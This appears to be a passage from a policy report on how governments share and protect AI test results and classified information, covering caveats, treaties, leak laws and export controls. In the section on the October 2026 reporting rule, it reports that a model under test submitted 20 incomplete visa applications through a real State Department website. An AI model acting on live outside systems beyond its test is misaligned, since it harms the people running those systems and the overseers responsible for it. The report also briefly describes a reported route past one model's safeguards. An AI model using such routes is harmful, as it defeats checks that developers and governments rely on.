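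The most important limit, which appears near the beginning of both agreements with Japan, is that the recipient's duties are subject to its own national law. The EU–UK agreement is more explicit about this. If a court or a parliamentary inquiry demands a secret, the recipient must tell the sender and take its views into account "to the maximum extent possible". The sender cannot veto the disclosure, but if the recipient's law still requires it, the recipient must try to limit who else sees the secret.

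### American markings and disclosure policy

American officials can restrict a document with markings, some of which can be combined. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars sharing the document with any foreign government, including the other Five Eyes members. REL TO, meaning "releasable to", is followed by a list of countries. A report marked REL TO USA, AUS, GBR can go to Australia and the UK, but a British official must ask before showing it to Canada.

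ORCON means "originator controlled", and it restricts American readers too. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, one US agency can normally pass classified information to another without asking the agency that produced it, unless that agency has marked the information as requiring permission. Intelligence agencies use the ORCON marking to require it. An analyst who wants to forward an ORCON report, or use part of it in a new one, must first get the originator's permission.

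These markings record a decision about who may see a document. The national disclosure policy governs that decision for classified military information. An interagency committee led by the Defense Department sets the highest classification level each country may receive in each category of information. A country might be eligible for Secret information on training but only Confidential information on weapons research. An official who wants to release something above that level needs an exception from the committee.

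Even when a release is under the ceiling, the official has to judge that it fits American foreign policy and military aims, that the US gains something definite from it, and that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the US does. The official should also release only the information needed for the purpose. Intelligence has separate release rules under the Director of National Intelligence.

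Much of this work happens outside Washington. American commanders in Japan have their own disclosure board and council, according to an instruction from USFJ, the headquarters of US forces there. The EU relies more on treaties. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), it sets up an agreement or administrative arrangement with a foreign government when it sees a need to exchange secrets.

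American markings bind American officials, who can lose their clearance or go to prison for ignoring them. The markings have much less force in Japan, where they matter mainly because the government has promised to respect the terms on which it receives information.

### What British criminal law adds

Section 6 of the *Official Secrets Act 1989* deals with secrets that the UK has entrusted to another state, but it is much narrower than a ban on passing them on.

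Suppose an official in Tokyo leaks AISI's finding to a blogger in Manchester, who publishes it. The blogger commits an offence only if the information relates to security or intelligence, defence or international relations, if the UK gave it to Japan in confidence, and if it leaked without Japan's authority. The publication must also be damaging, and the blogger must have known all this or had reasonable cause to believe it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

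The official in Tokyo does not commit this offence, because section 6 applies to someone who obtains the information through an unauthorised disclosure, and the official received it properly. Nor does a Japanese journalist who publishes the finding in Japan. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *Protection of Official Data* that the Act reaches disclosures abroad only by British citizens and Crown servants, meaning ministers, civil servants, soldiers and police. (The Act also covers anyone in the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man or a colony.)

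An even larger gap is that section 6 does not apply if the Japanese government itself decides to give the finding to a Japanese company, because the company has then received it with Japan's authority. The Act also treats authorisation from the recipient state as lawful authority to disclose. Japan might still have broken its security agreement with the UK.

British law gives more protection to governments that share secrets with the UK. Under section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, a Crown servant or government contractor commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure of confidential information obtained from another state. The information's confidentiality alone may be enough to show that disclosing it was likely to cause damage. An AISI official who leaked a confidential American result could therefore face prosecution in the UK. Executive Order 13526 contains a similar presumption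 that leaking a foreign government's information damages American national security.

Only the partner can easily prosecute its own officials, so a sender choosing between partners should look closely at each one's law on leaks. That law will not help if the partner's government itself wants to pass the information on.

### Sharing less as a punishment

No court would normally hear a complaint that one government had broken another's caveat. The UK and Japan have agreed to settle disagreements "solely through consultation", and neither of the other two agreements provides for a judge or compensation. A government that found a court might have to reveal more of the secret to prove its case.

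The sender can still stop sending. The EU–UK agreement expressly leaves each side free to provide nothing, so neither needs permission to cut the other off. Whether this deters a breach depends on what the partner stands to lose and how likely it is to be caught. A government that cared only about its own advantage would break a caveat if:

*G* > *d* × *V*

Here *G* is what the partner gains from the breach, *d* is the chance that the sender finds out, and *V* is the value of the future information the partner would then lose. Suppose that *G* is 10 and *V* is 100, in the same units. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 5, so the partner gains more from the breach than it expects to lose. At 20%, the expected loss is 20, and the partner does better by keeping its promise. Access logs and security visits raise *d*, so they can deter a breach even if they do not physically prevent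 it.

In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh argues that states sometimes deal with this problem through hierarchy. A powerful state supplies money, training or protection, and in return gets some control over how its partner collects and handles intelligence. This makes cheating easier to spot and gives the partner more to lose by it. Such control is much harder to arrange between equals, and a weaker state cannot demand it from a stronger one.

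The formula also assumes that the sender would carry out its threat. Cutting off a valuable partner hurts the sender too, and the partner knows this. The US and the UK came close to testing the threat between 2008 and 2010.

### The Binyam Mohamed case

Binyam Mohamed is an Ethiopian who used to live in the UK. The US held him in Pakistan in 2002 and moved him to its prison at Guantanamo Bay in 2004. In May 2008 he sued the British government for any material it held that might help him defend himself before an American military commission. He relied on the *Norwich Pharmacal* rule, under which someone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have to give the victim information about it.

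British files contained American intelligence about Mohamed's treatment. The High Court summarised some of it in seven short paragraphs of its judgment of 21 August 2008, but left them out of the public version. Mohamed's lawyers got access to the underlying material, with the British government's support. The argument that followed was about whether the public could read the seven paragraphs.

In February 2009 the judges wrote that the US had threatened to reconsider or end intelligence sharing if the summary was published, according to JURIST's *UK foreign minister denies court claim that US threatened to withhold intelligence* (2009). David Miliband, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that the US had made no such threat. The judges kept the summary secret at first, but decided in October to publish it. Miliband appealed, arguing that publication would break the control principle.

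Miliband lost on 10 February 2010. All three Court of Appeal judges upheld publication, according to the official summary of *Mohamed v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* [2010] EWCA Civ 65. In December 2009 a court in Washington, hearing another Guantanamo prisoner's case, had published findings about Mohamed's mistreatment. The Court of Appeal thought that this had already made the substance of the seven paragraphs public. Miliband told Parliament that the government would have won without the American ruling, and that the Court of Appeal had accepted originator control as "integral to intelligence sharing".

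The text is in the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Binyam Mohamed case* (2010). American officials had reported that they deliberately deprived Mohamed of sleep, threatened him, played on his fear of "disappearing" and shackled him during interviews. They were also keeping him under observation in case he harmed himself. The High Court concluded that anyone reading the reports would have understood what was happening to him. It thought one could readily describe the treatment as "at the very least cruel, inhuman and degrading". Miliband had often told Parliament that the government was defending the principle, not the contents.

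The US government complained at once. The Director of National Intelligence's office called the decision "not helpful", and The Independent quoted a White House spokesman as saying the ruling would have to "factor into our decision-making going forward". But IPS News reported that another White House official, speaking anonymously, said the US would not broadly review its intelligence links with Britain, because it needed close cooperation more than ever. This suggests that the threat to stop sharing was weaker than it had sounded, though individual American officers may still have become more careful about what they sent.

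The lasting change came in British law, where section 17 of the Justice and Security Act 2013 stops courts from ordering disclosure of sensitive information in *Norwich Pharmacal* claims. This covers anything that British intelligence services hold or have supplied, and a minister can extend it to other information by certifying that disclosure would harm national security or international relations. The Act also widened the use of closed hearings in civil cases, where a judge can consider secret evidence that the claimant never sees, while a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the claimant's interests. Someone in Mohamed's position today would find it much harder to get the documents.

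The comparison with AI is only partial. An interrogation report can be direct evidence of a crime by the government that wrote it, while an AI test result is unlikely to be. But a test result could show that a developer released a model after learning that it was dangerous. People harmed by the model would want to see that result, and the foreign government that sent it might want to protect the developer.

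### Does originator control hide wrongdoing?

The argument for originator control is that a government would share fewer secrets if it could not stop its partners from publishing them, and some warnings would never arrive. On this view, a court that publishes one foreign document deprives its own government of an unknown number of future ones. Walsh's work supports the premise, since he treats the fear that a partner will misuse information as a central obstacle to sharing it.

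Alasdair Roberts, who studies government secrecy, warns in *Blacked Out* (2006) and an earlier article on what he calls "ORCON creep" that the rule removes more information from democratic control as governments share more. A ministry's files fill up with papers that it may not release without a foreign government's permission. Its citizens' rights to information then cover a shrinking share of the information it holds, although nobody voted to reduce those rights.

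The Mohamed case illustrates Roberts's point well. The government whose consent was needed was the one accused of mistreating a prisoner, so it had an obvious reason to refuse. HRLC's *Torture, Executive Accountability and the Rule of Law* notes that the Lord Chief Justice thought the case raised questions of democratic accountability as well as secrecy. Two weeks after its ruling, the Court of Appeal gave a further judgment in circumstances it called "highly unusual". The dispute was about a passage in which one of the judges had criticised the Security Service, the UK's domestic intelligence agency. He had softened the passage after the government's lawyer complained.

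The case is weaker evidence on whether overriding the rule ends sharing. The US kept working with the UK, but an American court had already released much of the story, and both countries had a great deal to lose if cooperation stopped. A smaller partner that published an American secret that was not already public might well get a harsher response.

Much of the disagreement goes away if overseers can read a secret without publishing it. Mohamed's lawyers saw the American material long before the public did. But originator control can block even this private access if the sender regards a judge or a parliamentary committee as a third party. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the government to withhold lists of search terms supplied by the NSA from a parliamentary inquiry into surveillance. The US had not agreed to their release.

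The same court was stricter in 2020, in a case about Germany's foreign intelligence service. It held that the third-party rule must not prevent independent oversight, and that Germany should arrange its oversight and its agreements so that foreign partners no longer count the overseers as third parties. Other governments could do the same by naming their overseers as permitted readers before they receive any secrets. The sending government would have to agree, and it would have good reason to refuse if it had something to hide.

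## Do those rules cover AI evaluation results?

Those rules cover AI evaluation results only in part. Security agreements protect classified information, and many AI test results are unclassified. Civilian institutes produce most of them, working with models and technical details that companies hand over voluntarily. Legislators wrote most of the relevant law before any government was testing AI models, so the protection a result gets depends on what is in it, who holds it and what the holders have promised.

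### One finding in three papers

Suppose AISI splits the hypothetical finding about power companies' control systems into three papers for Japan. The first explains how the attack works and draws on intelligence about who might use it, so AISI classifies it as SECRET. The second, a summary for other testing institutes, is sensitive but not secret. The third is the developer's confidential account of the safeguards it plans to add.

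Japan's security agreement with the UK requires it to get the UK's consent before giving the SECRET paper to South Korea. The summary has weaker protection. British officials would probably mark it OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and the nearest American label is "controlled unclassified information". A security agreement covers a document with that kind of marking only if the two governments have matched the marking to one of the recipient's own levels. Otherwise the UK depends on whatever Japan promised when it accepted the summary, perhaps in a memorandum that neither side can enforce in court.

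The third paper should not be shared further without the developer's consent. If AISI sent it abroad without permission, the developer could sue in England for breach of confidence. But once Japan has the paper, the developer has no agreement with Japan to rely on.

| | SECRET paper | Sensitive summary | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may consent to onward transfer | The UK, plus any other originator | The UK, if Japan has promised to ask | The developer, probably through AISI |
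| A British official who leaks it | Up to two years in prison if the Official Secrets Act applies | The same if the Act covers the subject, otherwise discipline | Usually discipline, and a possible civil claim |
| An American official who leaks an equivalent | Up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act | Usually discipline, unless another law covers the contents | Up to one year in prison and loss of the job |

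Leaks that help a foreign government can bring longer sentences. Under the UK's National Security Act 2023, someone who discloses a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power without permission can be imprisoned for up to 14 years. US economic espionage law allows up to 15.

In Britain, leaking information can be a crime whatever its security marking. Section 4 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 covers information whose disclosure is likely to result in an offence, so an official who leaked a working attack could face prosecution even if nobody had marked it SECRET.

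### What developers have agreed to

The agreements between developers and testing institutes are the obvious place to settle who may see a company's information abroad, but few of their terms are public.

When the US AI Safety Institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it said it planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Both companies therefore knew that British testers might be involved. The US institute did not say in the announcement whether it could send the British institute a full test report, or whether the British institute could then share that report with others.

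CAISI renegotiated both agreements in 2026 and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow testing before and after a model's release, along with related research. The reported terms include nothing about foreign governments. The announcement of the agreements soon disappeared, and an unnamed source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said CAISI had to take it down while the White House worked on its June order.

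The UK has published its 2025 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are not legally binding and describe cooperation in general terms. They do not explain how AISI would get a company's consent before sending its information to another government. The public documents therefore do not show whether developers allow sharing abroad, or on what terms.

If an American agreement doesn't address the question, the default rule comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets or confidential business information without legal authority. The Act covers what an agency learns by examining something as well as what a company hands over, so it could cover a CAISI finding that reveals how a model works. CAISI could normally share such a finding if the developer consented or if a statute or valid regulation allowed it.

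The US Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the Act, though it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. A developer can only ask for that review if it knows about the decision. It may hear about a planned publication in time to object, but it could easily miss a confidential email to another government.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

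The EU has a written rule on sending companies' information abroad. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security and the integrity of classified information to the interests they should protect.

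The article lets the Commission and member states give confidential information to "regulatory authorities of third countries", but only where necessary and in line with the relevant international and trade agreements. They must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned that guarantees an adequate level of protection. This last condition matters most, because it requires the two sides to agree on protection before any information is shared.

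The conditions do not include the developer's consent. If they are met, the AI Office could send a developer's confidential information to a foreign regulator over the developer's objection, for example to warn about a weakness that testing revealed in a model's safeguards. Article 78 also has no separate rule on what the foreign regulator may do next, so the arrangement itself would have to forbid onward transfer.

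AISI and CAISI probably could not receive anything this way. They test models but do not regulate them, so they may not count as regulatory authorities.

Article 78 does not name any country that has a suitable arrangement, so a developer can't tell from the Act whether its information could be shared with the UK or the US. The EU's security agreement with the UK may not be enough, since most company secrets are unclassified. Anyone relying on the article would have to ask the Commission which arrangements exist and whether they cover AI.

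Medicines regulators have an arrangement that could serve as a model. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed a confidentiality commitment with the European Commission and the EU's medicines agency, which allowed the FDA to share full inspection reports with them, including trade secrets. Congress had authorized such sharing in 2012. The incentives are less comparable than the paperwork, because a drug company must let inspectors in to sell its product, while an AI developer that dislikes where its secrets went can refuse to give CAISI its next model.

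### Freedom of information

A member of the public can also ask for a test result. British and American law allow requests from anywhere in the world, including from rival developers.

AISI's parent department, DSIT, would handle a British request. It can refuse outright to release information from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC. It can also withhold anything a developer supplied in confidence, if the developer could successfully sue over the release. The exemption for confidential information is harder to apply to AISI's own findings, because AISI produced them. DSIT would probably argue that publishing them would harm national security or someone's commercial interests, and would then have to weigh that harm against the public interest in publication.

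British law also has an exemption for confidential information from another state. DSIT could use it to protect a CAISI report, but would again have to consider the public interest. A report that an American official sends to London therefore has good but not guaranteed protection against a British request.

American law lets agencies withhold classified information, information protected by another statute, and trade secrets or confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. Courts have generally not applied that last exemption to information an agency produced itself, unless releasing it would reveal what a company supplied. A journalist might therefore get CAISI's score for a model more easily than the technical details behind it.

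A sender's choice of American agency can matter as much as the wording of its caveat. An unclassified British result, for example, would be safer with the NSA than with CAISI. A separate statute lets the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, withhold sensitive information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. That statute does not cover the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, so CAISI would have to find another exemption, or an official with the right authority would have to classify the result.

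### When a test result counts as an export

American export controls apply to information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. A 2018 statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published by Mondaq.

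A headline score almost certainly falls outside that definition, because it contains no information about how to make anything. A transcript in which a model explains how to produce a listed pathogen could meet the definition, as could detailed instructions for developing intrusion software, which gets past a computer's protections. BIS's intrusion-software controls have an exception for reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, so CAISI could normally warn a foreign software company about a flaw in its software.

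If a document does contain controlled technology, the rules can apply in several situations:

- CAISI emails it to London. That is an export.
- A British evaluator on loan to CAISI reads it in Washington. That is a "deemed export" to the UK, even though the document never leaves the building.
- AISI forwards it from London to Seoul. That is a re-export, and American rules still apply because the technology came from the US.

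Whether a transfer needs a licence from Commerce depends on the technology and the destination, and much ordinary technology can go to the UK without one. There are also exceptions for some official government uses. But re-export control is one of the few rules here that still applies to information after it reaches a foreign government, and it can cover unclassified material.

The rules do not normally cover information that someone has published without restricting who can have it. AISI's public report on the Zero Energy cyber test can therefore be sent anywhere. That exclusion does not cover the full logs, even if AISI shares them with all the other members of the Network, because a private exchange among governments is not publication.

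### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

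Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the US.

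A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic little technical explanation. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, mostly by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

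The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often sent such letters about selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's lawyers identify two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

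2. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

According to Mayer Brown, both grounds were a stretch. Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power. The second ground concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

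On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a letter asking for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required.

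Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but after 12 June the order, as worded, would have required Anthropic to get a licence before giving AISI's foreign staff any further access.

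The restrictions lasted 18 days and ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption included foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June, he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

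### Did the directive cover test results?

The rules apparently do not cover AI evaluation results. The passages that news organisations quoted refer to the models, and Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic. Nothing in those passages stopped AISI from keeping its findings on Fable, or from sharing them with another government if Anthropic agreed. The government did not publish the letter, so an unquoted passage could change this answer.

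The reasoning behind the order could still apply to some evaluation results in future. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have been worried about model output that could be used in attacks, rather than claiming power over AI models in general. A full transcript may contain such output, for example a working attack on a named program. Commerce could try to name transcripts or attack code in its next letter, though it would have to explain why they count as controlled technology. It would have a much weaker case for restricting a score.

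### The June order and the October reporting rule

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed the executive order that set up the new testing route through the NSA, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order contains no rule on releasing models or results to foreign governments.

Under the order, developers may give the government early access to a model subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order does not define "appropriate", and these requirements apply to access to the models. A separate clause lets agencies share their classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", again without mentioning foreign recipients. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce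 in court.

The order left the details to the unpublished framework, which the White House planned to show only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the framework requires high-security storage for the models, limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who uses them. The reports don't mention equivalent rules for the test results.

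The same sources left it unclear whether a foreign government could be one of the "trusted partners" that get early access. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". An ally has a more practical problem because it cannot tell what American officials may send it or what they may do with its own findings.

The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, but that does not rule out another Anthropic-style letter. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that this disclaimer does not address export controls, and thinks a model that crosses the NSA's threshold is a strong candidate for them.

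Even less is public about the reporting rule of 9 October 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier, responded that developers must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

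None of the published accounts mentions a rule on who may read the reports or whether the US may send them abroad. This gap matters because an incident report can closely resemble an evaluation result. It may describe a test, a model's step-by-step actions and a flaw in someone's computer system. If the system belongs to a foreign government, that government needs the report quickly, while the developer may want to keep its own internal details private.

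Officials were still working on the process weeks later. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing it, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, published ten practices for handling incidents, including reporting. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them as voluntary. The next day Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, was still talking about developing a reporting process, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

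Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that Michael promised on 4 November to set out, within "the next week or two", all the laws that apply to American AI developers. Until officials publish rules on confidentiality, a developer should assume that an incident report could be shared beyond the office that receives it.

### Results that draw on nuclear or biological secrets

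The strictest American rules cover nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about designing nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. A transcript in which a model works out part of a weapon design could be secret even if the model used only public sources. Whether the Act can apply to ideas that private people work out is disputed. The government dropped its best-known case, against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, before the courts settled the point.

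Even if the developer agreed, CAISI could not release Restricted Data abroad without a cooperation agreement under the Act, like the one the US made with the UK in 1958. The recipient cannot pass the information on without American permission. Someone who reveals Restricted Data intending to harm the US or help a foreign nation can get life in prison.

Biology has no equivalent rule, so the ordinary classification system applies. If a tester builds a question from a secret report on a weapons programme, the question takes on the report's classification, as does any part of a transcript that reveals the secret. The agency that classified the report has a say in any foreign release, even if CAISI ran the test. A bare score can stay unclassified if it doesn't reveal what the questions were about.

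If a developer runs its own biological tests without using government secrets, the results are a trade secret, because American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A classified report and a company report could therefore describe the same dangerous ability, but disclosing the first could lead to prison, while little more than a confidentiality agreement would protect the second. The June order doesn't close that gap, because its classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

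## What happened when governments shared other security secrets?

When a partner leaks or misuses a secret, the sender usually complains, holds some information back for a while and then goes on sharing. The twelve-year American nuclear cut-off that began in 1946 is an exception, but a new law caused it rather than a partner's breach. None of the cases below involves an AI test result. Software flaws are the closest comparison, because AI tests can find them and a fix soon makes them worthless to an attacker. Nuclear secrets are a much looser comparison.

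### Nuclear secrets, 1943 to 1958

Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, British scientists joined the American project to build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would give information about it to anyone else without the other's consent.

The agreement was secret, and few members of Congress knew about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act stopped American officials from sharing most atomic information with any foreign government, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the US. Congress had become more anxious about spies, partly because British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who gave secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Canada, but the Act was not a punishment for a British breach.

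The cut-off delayed a British bomb but did not prevent one. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without American help, and Britain tested it in October 1952.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, did more direct damage. The Americans relied on British security checks when they let him work on the bomb, and he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. When he confessed in January 1950, he was a senior scientist at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and British-American talks on closer cooperation soon collapsed. The British government had wanted to keep the secret but had misjudged Fuchs, and the disclosure was irreversible.

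Congress relaxed the law in 1954. Under the agreement that followed, reproduced in FCDO (1955), the US would give the UK only what the new law allowed, which included information on subjects such as training and defence plans but not the design of a weapon's nuclear parts. Congress went further after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 and the UK tested a hydrogen bomb a month later. It allowed officials to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress by itself, so the UK's own weapons work helped it regain American help.

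The two governments signed a new agreement on 3 July 1958, and it is still in force. Its text, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), has several clauses that would also suit a sensitive test result:

- Neither country may give the other's secrets to a third country or an international organisation without permission. The one exception is when the sender has said that it already gave that country the same information.
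- The sender can name the categories of people who may see a secret and limit how widely it circulates inside the other government.
- The recipient may use a secret only for defence plans in both countries' interests, unless the two agree on a civil use.
- Neither country may let its security standards fall below those in force when the agreement began.
- Nobody may apply for a patent on an invention that uses the shared secrets, except on agreed terms. This matters because a patent application could reveal a secret that the original document never left the building to reveal.

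A minister told the House of Commons that the third-country clause also applied to cooperation with the Commonwealth, according to Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA atomic energy*. Britain could not share American secrets with Australia unless the United States agreed, even though Australia had let Britain test bombs on its territory.

Either government could end the exchange of information only at the end of the first ten years or of a later five-year term, and only with a year's notice. This gave the UK some protection against another sudden cut-off, but each government could still refuse to send information it thought too risky.

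The comparison with AI is weak on how long secrets matter and who owns them. A bomb design stays dangerous for decades, while some of what an AI testing institute knows is outdated within months. In 1958 the two governments controlled nearly all the information they were exchanging, whereas AI companies own much of what a testing institute knows. The 1946 cut-off still shows the risk of promises that only a few officials know about, because a legislature can override them without realising it.

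### Canada's files on Maher Arar

American officials arrested Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, at a New York airport on 26 September 2002. They held him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. He got home more than a year after his arrest, and no country ever charged him with a crime.

Canada later appointed a judge, Dennis O'Connor, to investigate what its officials had done. The Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006) traces the case to Project A-O Canada, a Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) unit that was investigating another man, Abdullah Almalki, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The unit's officers noticed Arar when he met Almalki at an Ottawa café that October. They wanted to interview him as a witness and never considered him a suspect.

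But when the unit asked US Customs to look out for Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh, it described the couple as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. O'Connor found no basis for this. The unit later gave American agencies its entire database on three CDs, without first checking what was relevant or reliable.

RCMP policy required a written caveat on everything the force sent to another agency, but Project A-O Canada sent information without caveats. The unit's managers believed that "caveats were down" after the attacks. Senior officers had agreed with the Americans to share information quickly and had passed this down by word of mouth. They later denied having meant to suspend the policy. Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, never stopped attaching caveats, and the American agencies often attached them to what they sent Canada. Project A-O Canada also gave the Americans documents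 from CSIS and Canada Customs without asking either agency, in breach of the caveats on them.

O'Connor concluded that American officials very likely relied on RCMP information when they decided to detain Arar and remove him to Syria. He could not be certain, because the US government declined to give evidence. He found no evidence that Canadian officials had taken part in the decision or gone along with it.

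A caveat might not have saved Arar. As the Arar Commission acknowledged, caveats depend on trust and are not legally enforceable, and the Americans were ready to take extreme measures against people they thought were terrorists. But a caveat would have required them to ask before using the information in removal proceedings, and O'Connor assumed that the RCMP would have refused. That request would also have given the police a chance to correct their mistakes. The unit did send one correction, a fax on 4 October telling the Americans that it could not say Arar had links to al-Qaeda, but he was in Syria five days later.

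O'Connor made 23 recommendations, according to the House of Commons of Canada. He wanted caveats to specify which agency may read the information, ban its use in legal proceedings without consent, and specify whom to contact for permission. He also wanted Canada to complain formally to any foreign agency that misused Canadian information, and to that country's foreign minister. IRPP's *Arar* recounts that Stephen Harper's government accepted all the recommendations, apologised to Arar and compensated him. O'Connor strongly supported continued sharing with the US, and his inquiry led to no announced break in it.

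AI results rarely name a person who could end up in a foreign prison, but missing context is the same problem for them. If AISI had told a partner only that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run of the Zero Energy test, the partner might have concluded that the model could break into a well-defended company from outside. The test could not show this because of the router mistake. A caveat on an AI result should therefore cover what the result does not establish, as well as who may read it.

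### Two leaks by an ally in May 2017

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. British officials shared details of the investigation with the US, expecting to decide when to make them public. American officials gave reporters the bomber's name before Manchester police had released it. On the morning of 24 May the home secretary, Amber Rudd, publicly told the Americans to stop. Prospect's *The Manchester attack revealed crucial differences* notes that the New York Times published photographs of the bomb's remains later that day.

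That Wednesday, the police stopped sending the Americans information about the bombing. They resumed late on Thursday after receiving what Mark Rowley, Britain's top counter-terrorism officer, called "fresh assurances", according to DW's *UK resumes intelligence-sharing with US* (2017). Donald Trump, then in his first term, condemned the leaks and ordered the Justice Department to investigate.

Forces News' *Manchester Attack Police 'Not Sharing With US'* reported that the brief halt applied only to the police, so Britain's intelligence agencies kept their usual arrangements with the Americans. A government source told the Guardian that Downing Street had played no part in the decision.

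The punishment for a leak can be small. The US lost one day of British police information, about 0.3% of a year's worth. The public embarrassment probably mattered more, since Theresa May raised the leaks with Trump at a NATO summit. A partner that quietly leaked a test result to a company instead of a newspaper would not face that public embarrassment.

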